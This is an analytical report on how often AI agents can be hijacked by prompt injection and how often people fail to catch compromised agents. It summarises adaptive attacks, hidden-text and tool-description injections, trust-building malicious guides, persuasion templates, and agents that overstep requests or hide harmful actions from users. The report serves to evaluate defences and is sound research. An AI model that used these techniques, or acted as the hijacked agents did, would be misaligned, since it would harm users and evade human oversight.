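Many studies reuse a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. This makes results easy to reproduce, but developers can train a model on the same attacks or tune a defence to stop them. A low success rate may then mean only that the agent resists the attacks on that list. In an adaptive attack, the attacker instead revises the attack in response to the target's behaviour or defences.

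In its January 2025 tests, CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters malicious instructions while doing an ordinary task. The strongest known attack hijacked an agent running an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of scenarios. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the strongest of these succeeded in 81%.

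This comparison is unusually convincing because the testers developed their attacks on one random set of user tasks and measured them on another. They therefore could not have reached 81% by retrying until an attack succeeded on each test task. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other simulated environments, which the testers had not designed them for.

That model is long out of date, but Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in October 2025 when they attacked 12 published defences. Most of the papers introducing those defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored the target's responses, and kept and revised the most promising candidates. The three defences below were tested against AgentDojo's fixed attacks and then against an adaptive search.

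| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text so that the model gives it more attention | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Separate filters that scan text for attacks did little better. The search had a success rate above 90% against three of the four filters and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard.

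The higher rates do not show what an ordinary criminal would achieve. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and when their search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each try. Someone who emails forged invoices to a wholesaler gets much less feedback. The search could also fail many times before finding a text that worked, so part of the gap in the table probably comes from the number of tries rather than from adaptation, a problem that CAISI's comparison avoids.

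Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who had only limited information about the target. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A rate from fixed attacks is therefore best read as a minimum for a determined attacker. An adaptive test raises that minimum but doesn't set a maximum, because someone may still find a better attack.

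Fixed lists of attacks are still useful for checking whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* is meant for this kind of testing during agent development. Its initial version prioritises reproducible records and a stable scenario format over benchmark-style scores.

### How much chance can explain

Even a well-designed test covers only a sample of possible attacks, so a different sample might have given a different rate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For small samples, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

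(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If an attack succeeds in 2 of 5 scenarios, p is 0.4 and n is 5. The centre of the interval is then 0.443 and its half-width is 0.326, which gives a range of about 12% to 77%. With a range that wide, the agent could resist most attacks or fall for most of them.

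A measured success rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. With no successes in n scenarios, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 43% for five scenarios and about 4% for a hundred.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same scenario usually are not. The formula gives a range of 19% to 33% for PyRIT's 35 successes in 138 runs. But 39 of the 46 scenarios had the same result in all three runs, so the second and third runs added little information. If the sample is treated as 46 observations with the same success rate, the range widens to 15% to 39%.

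A confidence interval does not correct for an unrepresentative choice of scenarios. Researchers choose scenarios for being interesting, severe or easy to check, and nobody has a list of all real attacks to sample from.

### AASTF and its 40% for both threats

The closest thing to a table of success rates by OWASP category comes from AASTF (2026), an open-source testing framework by a single author, Adarsh Keshri. It runs 50 scenarios, five per category, with simulated tools so that no real emails are sent. The results, dated April 2026, cover three configurations: GPT-4o mini on the LangGraph harness, a model identified only as "Model C" on LangGraph, and GPT-4o mini on the CrewAI harness.

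The attack success rate for both human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) and rogue agents (ASI10) is 40% in all three configurations, the lowest of the ten categories. The other categories average between 53.3%, for insecure communication between agents, and 86.7%, for cascading failures. The explanation given is that these two categories are harder to exploit reliably because success depends on the agent producing specific output formats or following specific control signals.

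These figures cannot serve as measurements. A note at the top of the results page describes them as "illustrative/projected" and based on an 84.30% success rate from a different benchmark. The same page gives dates, software versions and run counts, as if an experiment had been run. The draft paper *AASTF* (Keshri, 2026) presents the same percentages as observed results and omits the note. A projection from another benchmark's overall success rate cannot show whether one OWASP category is harder to exploit than another.

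The published method gives another reason for doubt. Under AASTF's rules, a scenario could enter the collection only if it succeeded against GPT-4o mini in at least two of three trial runs, and the final verdict is also decided by the majority of three runs. GPT-4o mini should therefore have failed nearly every scenario, but it failed only 31 of 50 in LangGraph, and only two of five for each of ASI09 and ASI10. A different harness in the trial runs might explain part of the gap, but the rules do not mention one.

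Even if all the runs took place as described, each 40% would mean two scenarios out of five, with the 12% to 77% interval calculated above. The same formula gives 38% to 96% for LangGraph's four out of five on cascading failures. These intervals overlap so much that the order of the categories could easily be due to chance. Agreement between the three configurations adds little evidence that the order is real, since all three were tested on the same five scenarios.

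The criteria are also narrower than the category names. For ASI09, the test searches the agent's output for preset confirmation phrases and assumes that a human reviewer would accept them as genuine, but no reviewer takes part. An attacker only needs the payment to be approved, so an agent could mislead the bookkeeper in different words and still pass the test. The stated explanation, that these attacks depend on specific output formats, may therefore describe the detector better than the agent.

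For ASI10, the test sends a stop signal partway through the run and checks whether the agent keeps calling tools. This is sensible to measure, but it covers only a small part of rogue behaviour. The wholesaler's compromised assistant, which hides complaints and diverts payments, might stop immediately when told to, and so pass. An agent could also fail without disobeying, if its harness did not pass the signal to the model.

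### A second test that counted refusals as failures

Keshri also tested three command-line coding agents. Unlike the first set of results, these are not labelled as projected. Keshri reports running each agent once on each of 15 scenarios, with a prompt asking it to follow the instructions in a colleague's code comment exactly. That wording makes the results harder to interpret, because the user has told the agent to obey the text that contains the attack. The published failure rates were 47% for OpenAI's Codex running gpt-5.4, 60% for an agent named only as "CLI Agent B", and 27% for Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

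The test had no access to the agents' tool calls, so it scored them by words in their output. Many refusals contained those words. For example, an agent that refused to run a malicious command but quoted it in its explanation was counted as vulnerable. Keshri attributes six of Codex's seven failures and all nine of CLI Agent B's to this scoring error, and rates all three agents at 100% for correctly refusing malicious actions.

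If success means a completed harmful action, Keshri's own assessment implies 0 of 15 for each agent. Counting partial compliance would give a third set of figures, because in three of its four failures Gemini began searching the user's files before it refused. Keshri argues that repeating an attacker's web address is itself a risk, since the address could reach a log or another agent that acts on it. That may be true, but repeating an address is different from being hijacked, and Keshri planned a separate verdict for it in a later version.

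In one ASI09 scenario, the attacker wanted the agent to give a human approver a false confirmation. Codex and CLI Agent B both refused, but AASTF's comparison marks only Codex as safe. It marks CLI Agent B as vulnerable because that agent's longer refusal, which explained the deception more fully, repeated words about false confirmations.

For ASI10, the test had a single scenario, in which a message was disguised as an official change to the model's policies. All three agents passed. With no failures in one trial, the interval for each agent's failure rate runs from 0% to 79%, which is too wide to be of much use. This result also can't fill a gap in the first test, where the same scenario number refers to an agent that leaves a background process running after its task is over.

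### What the 84.30% figure measures

AASTF's projections use a figure of 84.30% from Agent Security Bench, which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The benchmark tests ten prompt injection attacks, a memory-poisoning attack, a backdoor attack and four mixtures of attacks across 13 language models. The 84.30% is the highest average attack success rate in its results.

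AASTF's documents describe the 84.30% figure in several ways. Keshri's technical report opens by calling it the share of production AI agents that adversarial input can hijack. The draft paper calls it an average across ten agent frameworks. The software's download page says that up to 84.30% of agent tasks "were successfully attacked in published benchmarks". This wording is the closest to the original because "up to" signals a maximum.

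The first version changes both the population and the unit. Agent Security Bench did not survey agents that firms have in production, so its results don't show what share of them is vulnerable. The share of attacks that succeed is also a different measure from the share of agents that are vulnerable. If every agent in a group fell for 84% of attacks, an attacker could hijack every one of them.

Keshri also compares the 84.30% with AASTF's range of 54% to 70%, and suggests that newer harnesses and a narrower set of attacks explain the difference. But the two sets of figures come from different attacks and criteria, and one is a projection, so the gap between them isn't a measured difference that needs explaining.

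### No sound rates by OWASP category yet

As of December 2026, no sound set of measured success rates appears to exist for the ten OWASP categories. Producing one would require agreed definitions, many more than five scenarios per category and, for ASI09, human participants.

Work on common methods is at an early stage. In January, CAISI (2026) asked for information on how to measure and improve agent security. In July, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a China Mobile proposal to an internet standards group, set out 55 metrics under four headings. It is a first draft and expires in January 2027. For now, the usable evidence on misplaced trust and rogue behaviour comes from experiments on particular events, which the researchers mostly did not label ASI09 or ASI10.

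## How often do people trust an agent that has been turned against them?

Testing the wholesaler's assistant alone can show that its summary is misleading, but the attack succeeds only if the bookkeeper believes the summary and acts on it. The bookkeeper might release the batch without reading it, check the new account number against the paper file, or phone the supplier. Measuring how often each happens requires an experiment with people.

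The chance that one attempt does harm is therefore a product:

P(harm) = P(agent misleads the person) × P(person goes along, given that the agent misleads them)

Tests of models estimate how often an attacked agent misleads its user, and experiments with people estimate how often users then go along with it. If an attack makes the agent mislead the user in 2% of attempts, and the user goes along in 90% of those cases, 1.8% of attempts do harm. The overall risk can therefore be low even when people usually go along, if the agent is hard to compromise.

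In experiments published in 2026, the people in charge failed to stop between 24% and 91% of harmful requests or manipulated results. The rate was lowest when a screen showed them the evidence, in a study where half of all requests were harmful. It was highest among people who were simply trying to finish a job.

### Nine compromised assistants

That job-finishing experiment is the most direct test of ASI09 in its human sense. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. About 87% used language models frequently or every day, and 39% had IT or other technical jobs. The participants did their tasks in HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with a functioning email client, PDF CVs and a code repository. Each had a role, such as a manager choosing between job candidates, and an assistant running on GPT-4o.

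The researchers built nine scenarios, and each participant completed three of them in a session of about 40 minutes.

| The assistant's task | How it was compromised | What the person received |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advert | A letter with an odd foreign spelling |
| Rank job candidates | Invisible layer in a CV | An inflated ranking for one candidate |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire | A falsely high risk score |
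| Assess a candidate's code | Planted comment in the code | A flawed assessment |
| Answer a question from the web | Malicious page at the top of the search results | Invented citations |
| Suggest a software library | Poisoned guide in its stored documents | A recommendation for a malicious package |
| Book appointments and travel | Poor separation between tasks | A flight booking that disclosed a health condition |
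| Reply to email | Instructions in an incoming email | A leak of personal data, with the evidence deleted |
| Compare ride prices | Doctored description of a tool | A rival's fare inflated by $10 |

In trials before the study, these manipulations worked on GPT-4o 98.9% of the time. Nearly every participant therefore faced an assistant that was misleading them, so the results depend mostly on how participants responded.

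The questionnaire asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the output. An answer of "yes" or "unsure" counted as noticing, and those participants then described what they had noticed in their own words. Participants who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start noticed something 8.6% of the time and correctly described the attack 2.7% of the time. Before the tasks, 75% of all participants had said they were confident they could spot problems in an AI system's output. Confidence made almost no difference, as confident participants noticed something 8.0% of the time and the rest did so 8.9% of the time.

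Li, Dai and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is more likely a share of attacked tasks. Their overall rate across all types of warning is 14.1%, which would be about 43 of the 303 participants, but another of their tables lists 85 people who noticed an attack. Both figures can be right if the 14.1% is a share of tasks and each person had three chances to notice an attack. In that case, about 28% of participants noticed at least one.

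People who had seen only the disclaimer noticed the manipulation at similar rates in each scenario: 6.3% for the cover letter, 7.3% for the medical report, 9.3% for the email leak and 9.8% for the invented citations. Participants rated the medical attack the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, and Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that people recognise when a task is risky but don't act more carefully. The evidence for this is weak, because the sample questionnaire asks about severity only after revealing the manipulation, so the ratings may not reflect what people thought while working.

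### Expertise and mistakes in reasoning

Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants. With only the disclaimer, they noticed 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. When the assistant recommended a malicious software package, no expert noticed, while 8.1% of the others did. Li, Dai and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts check the quality of the work but trust the process behind it. They may be right, but a gap of 2.8 points between groups of 69 and 114 people could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

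Of the participants who reported low trust in the assistant's output, 23% noticed the manipulation, compared with 7% of those who reported high trust. Participants reported their trust after the task, and noticing a manipulation would naturally lower it, so low trust may not predict who will notice one.

From participants' comments, Li, Dai and colleagues identify six mistakes in reasoning:

- Task-focused tunnelling: people concentrate on finishing the job and have no attention left for security.
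- Partial verification: they check the first few results and trust the rest.
- Utility override: they find the agent so useful that they set their concerns aside.
- Transparency preference: they take a security warning as the mark of a well-made system and trust it more.
- Algorithmic adherence: they assume that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
- Vigilance degradation: after good experiences, they check less.

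The bookkeeper could make several of these mistakes in one afternoon, for instance by checking only the first two invoices against their purchase orders and then releasing all eight. But the comments are people's own explanations and may not match what they did.

The experiment also leaves open how much harm would have followed, because it measured only whether people noticed the manipulation, and someone who notices nothing may still pick the right job candidate. Some manipulations were hard to notice, such as a $10 difference in a fare that the user had no independent way of knowing. All three of a participant's tasks contained a manipulation, so the experiment can't show how often people report something odd when nothing is wrong. Participants also learned about one manipulation from the questionnaire before answering questions about the next, which should have made them more alert. The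 attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted to a particular user might do better.

### Mistakes that people miss without an attacker

People also overlook an agent's ordinary errors, which suggests that the low rates in HAT-Lab are not specific to its attacks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, either because they ran only generic checks or because they misread the evidence of a defect.

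In interviews with 12 regular AI users, one person said they had checked an assistant's work at first before deciding, "Okay, I can offload this." Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. A compromised agent whose summary shows no sign of the attack gives users no such warning, and Dziemian and colleagues' public competition required attackers to stay hidden from the user.

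Human oversight can still help when the manipulation is visible on the screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing a web-browsing agent, on websites designed to manipulate their choices. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

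An agent can also ask permission for something it should never have proposed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40% of the overreaching ones.

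Approval varied widely between actions. About 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Many people probably welcomed the call, so approving an action outside the task isn't always misplaced trust. It is harder to explain in this way why 35% let the assistant read private messages.

### Why people stop reading approval requests

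*Security of OpenClaw Agents* describes two ways approval can fail. One is missing confirmation, where the agent treats a vague instruction, or a permission the user gave once, as standing authority, and deletes files, sends bulk messages or changes settings without asking. For example, if the bookkeeper once told the assistant to update one supplier's details, it might treat that as permission to update any supplier's.

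Consent fatigue is the opposite problem, in which the agent asks for confirmation so often that users stop reading the prompts. It gets worse when the prompts look alike and don't explain why a particular action deserves attention. The survey gives no rates for either problem, and its evidence for fatigue comes from research on online privacy. It does show that adding a confirmation where one was missing can worsen fatigue.

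Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of such requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August, the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Rejections don't necessarily show attention to security either, since people may reject a plan because they dislike its design. To measure attention, researchers have to plant a request that a careful person would refuse.

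Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

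Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

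*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts. In 31, the approval prompt told the user too little, for instance by naming a script without showing what it would do.

### Would real users be more careful?

Participants in experiments have little to lose. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects, Hossain and colleagues' participants were unpaid volunteers, and participants in HAT-Lab would not lose their jobs over a bad hire. A bookkeeper whose employer could lose €8,400 has more reason to check an account number.

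Real users see many more requests than the participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did, and far fewer of them are harmful. Each participant made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful. With a plain approval prompt, participants approved 55% of the harmful ones. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary prompts, and 86% approved it. Reviewers who almost never see a harmful request have little reason to expect one, though rarity may not explain the whole gap because the two experiments used different people and tasks.

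Experienced users may also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to more than 40% by a user's 750th session. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

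Supervising an agent this way is reasonable when its code fails visibly, but it offers less protection against a concealed attack, because people need some sign of trouble before they step in. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The wholesaler's bookkeeper would see nothing to correct in eight invoices that all appear to match.

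Because the stakes were low, the experiments probably overestimate how often people would trust a compromised agent in rare, important decisions, such as a single large payment that someone has been told to scrutinise. They may well underestimate it for a daily batch of routine approvals.

### Changes to the interface with measured effects

Several experiments compared different warnings, prompts or permission systems, each with its own measure of success.

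| Change | Compared with | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder beside every reply | A disclaimer at the start | Noticing rose from 8.6% to 20.0% | Li, Dai and colleagues |
| An alert that interrupts the user | A disclaimer at the start | Noticing rose from 8.6% to 25.0% | Li, Dai and colleagues |
| The user's original restriction and a full log of events | A plain approval prompt | Harmful approvals fell from 55.0% to 32.5% | Hossain and colleagues |
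| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | The full log | Harmful approvals fell from 32.5% to 24.2%, possibly by chance | Hossain and colleagues |
| Standing rules that the user sets in advance | Approval of every action | Users blocked about 20 points less overreach | Yan |
| An automatic check of each action | Approval by a person | Dangerous commands caught rose from 13.6% to 89% | Anthropic |

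The interrupting alert appeared when the assistant's output was suspicious, but people still reported nothing odd three quarters of the time. The alert helped most where checking was easy. The rate at which people noticed the problem rose from 9.8% to 50% for the invented citations and from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letter, but only from 9.3% to 15% for the email leak.

Warnings can also reassure people. Li, Dai and colleagues found that people who missed an attack despite reminders or alerts often trusted AI systems more afterwards. The size of the warnings' benefit is uncertain because the paper reports group sizes inconsistently. The text describes three balanced groups of about 100, while the tables show 183 people with the disclaimer and 60 with each of the other warnings.

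Better information has a clearer effect. Hossain and colleagues tested a case much like the wholesaler's. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name look fine, so a user who sees only a plain prompt can't spot the problem. A user with the full log can find it by tracing the file's history. The consequence view shows in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products still show only a raw command on a single line.

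The consequence view slowed decisions, with a median of 33 seconds compared with 16 for the plain prompt. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, the view did no better than the log. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. The view also depends on software that correctly traces where each file came from. In a separate test, that software flagged 107 of 120 violations, and a missed violation could look safe on the bookkeeper's screen.

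Yan's standing rules failed for a different reason. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action outside the task, they approved it 67% of the time. That rate is high partly because people who had chosen "never" did not get the prompts. Even so, the group with standing rules let through more actions outside the task in total.

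Narrower permissions may reduce the number of prompts with less risk. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted lasting permission 3.5 times as often when it covered a specific boundary, such as particular files, as when it covered a whole tool. The system could then allow 42% of tool calls without asking again. A narrow permission limits the access an inattentive user grants, but it does not make the user more attentive.

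Anthropic's automatic check had the largest effect, and it takes most of the decisions away from the person. The company was testing its own product, and the comparison was with testers who mostly clicked through the approval prompts. The company's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and warns against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but ignores the agent's prose, so it might stop the wholesaler's assistant from changing a supplier's bank details but would not alert the bookkeeper to an omission in the four o'clock summary.

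## How often can an agent be made to trust the wrong source?

A forged invoice or another agent usually has to mislead the wholesaler's assistant before the assistant can mislead the bookkeeper. Measured success rates for this step vary widely between studies. In a public competition, attackers succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. In a study where a website helped the agent before exploiting it, the attack succeeded in 61% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the agent. Part of the gap comes from how researchers chose and counted the attacks, and the rest comes from agents following a harmful request more often when it fits their task and its source has already been useful.

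### 272,000 attempts in a public competition

The lowest rates come from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025 in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition with several of the companies whose models it tested, but contestants saw only randomised names for the models.

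In each scenario, the agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and the contestant controlled one piece of the content the agent read next. A program checked whether the agent took a specified harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply hid this from the user. In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks. In seven others it had to pass only the action check, and in two only the reply check.

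The concealment requirement lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and its reply met the concealment requirement in about 53% of those cases, giving the 8.5% rate. Only 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions met the requirement, so its rate for the action alone was probably about 2%. If the wholesaler's assistant diverted a payment but listed the new account in its summary, the attack would have counted as a failure in most of these scenarios, even though a hurried bookkeeper might still release the money.

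Contestants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to ask for a verdict, and they asked for one on only 67,634 attempts. Of these, 12.8% succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Someone emailing a forged invoice would know much less. But the rates are averages that include beginners' attempts and approaches that never worked, so a skilled attacker could succeed more often. At least one attack worked against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

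### Settings and strategies

Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools such as email or shopping services, at 4.8% of attempts. The rate was 3.1% for agents that operated a graphical interface by looking at screenshots and clicking, and 2.5% for coding agents. Two models were easier to attack when using a graphical interface than when calling tools. The rates were 16.2% and 8.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1.1% and 0.6% for Claude Opus 4.5.

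Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. Planting text that imitates the model's own reasoning was the most successful, working in 4.3% of attempts. Telling the agent to suspend its critical judgement worked in 4.1%, and promising rewards or threatening punishment in 4.0%. None of these is far above the overall success rate of 3.2%, so the choice of strategy alone made little difference.

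The particular wording mattered more. With small changes, one template that presents the conversation as a simulation with its own controls worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. One contestant submitted all 63 successful versions of it.

### Results from system cards

AI developers also publish attack rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat summarised the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

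| Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | Up to 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | Up to 200 | On | 57.1% |

The same model was therefore either immune to the tested attack or likely to fall for it eventually, depending on the setting. The safeguards helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more than half the time. For an agent that reads forty invoices a week, the success rate after many attempts is more useful than the rate for a single attempt, because a fraudster can keep sending invoices.

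Later models appear more resistant. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet seen on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, and that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6, especially against prompt injection. These comparisons show the direction of change but not how often attacks still work. The February rates also can't be assumed to apply to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are all newer models.

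### A website that helps before it attacks

Contestants in the public competition could influence the agent with only one piece of text. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker time to earn the agent's trust first. They built 56 simulated office systems, one for each pairing of eight kinds of work with seven kinds of harm, and gave coding agents ordinary tasks in them. An agent that searched for instructions could find a guide on a website the attacker controlled.

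The guide began with five pieces of correct help, each of which the agent could check. The last page then presented a harmful action as a required step. In a travel-reimbursement task, for example, the required step was to send an outside company a confirmation letter in the finance department's name. The letter was unnecessary, because the claim would have been paid the next day through the normal internal approval. The page also cited a policy number and a four o'clock deadline, neither of which the agent could verify.

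A scenario counted as a success if the server recorded the harmful change in at least one of two tries. The attack succeeded in 48 of the 56 scenarios (85.7%) against Codex with GPT-5.5, in 38 (67.9%) against ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash and in 34 (60.7%) against QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus. The average was 71.4%. A control without malicious content produced no harmful changes.

| Type of harm | Successes | Rate |
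|---|---|---|
| Signing or confirming something to an outside party | 24 of 24 | 100% |
| Changing a critical record or setting | 18 of 24 | 75% |
| Deleting something irreversibly | 18 of 24 | 75% |
| Leaking data | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| Running untrusted code | 16 of 24 | 67% |
| Weakening a protection | 14 of 24 | 58% |
| Granting an unauthorised permission | 13 of 24 | 54% |

The count for untrusted code can be calculated from the totals for the three agents. The 100% success rate for outside signing is doubtful, because Xu and colleagues also write that ZCode resisted this harm in almost all scenarios, which can't be right if all 24 attacks succeeded. The differences in success rate between most of the other harms are small enough to be due to chance.

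The evidence on the value of the help is stronger, because Xu and colleagues varied the amount of help while keeping the scenarios the same. With no help beforehand, the attack succeeded in 25.0% of scenarios on Codex and 37.5% on ZCode. With five pieces of help, the rates were 85.7% and 67.9%. Two existing injection methods also worked more often after the same help. The success rate of one rose from 25.0% to 55.4% on ZCode, but only from 23.2% to 32.1% on Codex.

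Codex apparently needed a plausible reason to obey the source as well as useful help from it. When Xu and colleagues kept the five pieces of help but removed the appeal to policy, the rate on Codex fell to 12.5%. It fell to 21% when they removed the deadline and to 29% when they removed the official-looking branding. They describe the effect as "trust-like" and don't claim to know what happens inside the model. After five correct steps, an agent may just be treating the site as the manual for its task, which would produce the same behaviour.

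An attacker would need to know a firm's workflow well enough to write such a guide, and the agent would have to find it. To test whether an agent would find one, the researchers put harmless versions on the public web. ZCode found the right page in 46 of 56 tasks and used it in 43. In most of the other cases, similar pages ranked higher in the search results.

ZCode failed less often with the older GLM-5.1 than with the newer model, in 25.0% of scenarios, because GLM-5.1 checked more for itself and refused more often. The attack never succeeded on either ZCode or Codex after instructions were added requiring any sensitive action to be necessary, permitted, and requested by the user or the firm's own rules. The agents still completed all their tasks. However, that test used the original attack, and an attacker who knew about the new instructions might have found a way around them.

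### Persuasion, position and tailoring

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined which details of an attack persuade an agent. They planted text in copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. They combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 attack templates and ran all 630 combinations on each of six models from 2025.

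The agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 13%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 43%. Llama 4 Maverick clicked in 17% of runs, but it completed only 22% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it. Its click rate may be low partly because it often got stuck before reaching the attack.

The templates used seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, each in 540 runs. Claims that other people had already complied worked in 32% of runs, appeals to consistency with an earlier commitment in 31%, and appeals to a shared identity in 18%. These differences are small compared with the effect of the page's design. In a direct comparison on the Gmail copy, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked a planted button 46% of the time and a planted hyperlink 6% of the time. Two other models showed similar gaps.

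Attacks also worked best where agents expected to find the information they needed. On the LinkedIn copy, users asked agents to find out where a job candidate could legally work. An attack in the candidate's "About" section succeeded 52% of the time when the user had not said where to look, and 59% when the user had pointed the agent to that section. The same kind of attack in a random post succeeded at most 4% of the time. For the wholesaler's assistant, the equivalent of the "About" section would be the bank details on an invoice.

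Korgul and colleagues tested tailoring by changing no more than a fifth of each attack's text so that it referred to the agent's task. In a calendar task, for instance, "the content" might become "the meeting details". The average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. However, GPT-5 never clicked in the food-delivery task with either wording, and DeepSeek-R1's rate there fell slightly. With only two tasks, the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is consistent with the results for the fraudulent guides, whose harmful requests also looked like the next step of the job.

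### Phishing emails written for the agent

Phishing emails are a good test of misplaced trust because they can deceive without containing instructions aimed at a model. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave an email assistant one message at a time and let it choose an action, such as reporting the message, archiving it, replying or clicking a link. They excluded attacks that tell the model to ignore its instructions. They counted an agent as complying if it chose to click a link, chose to provide information or drafted an unsafe reply.

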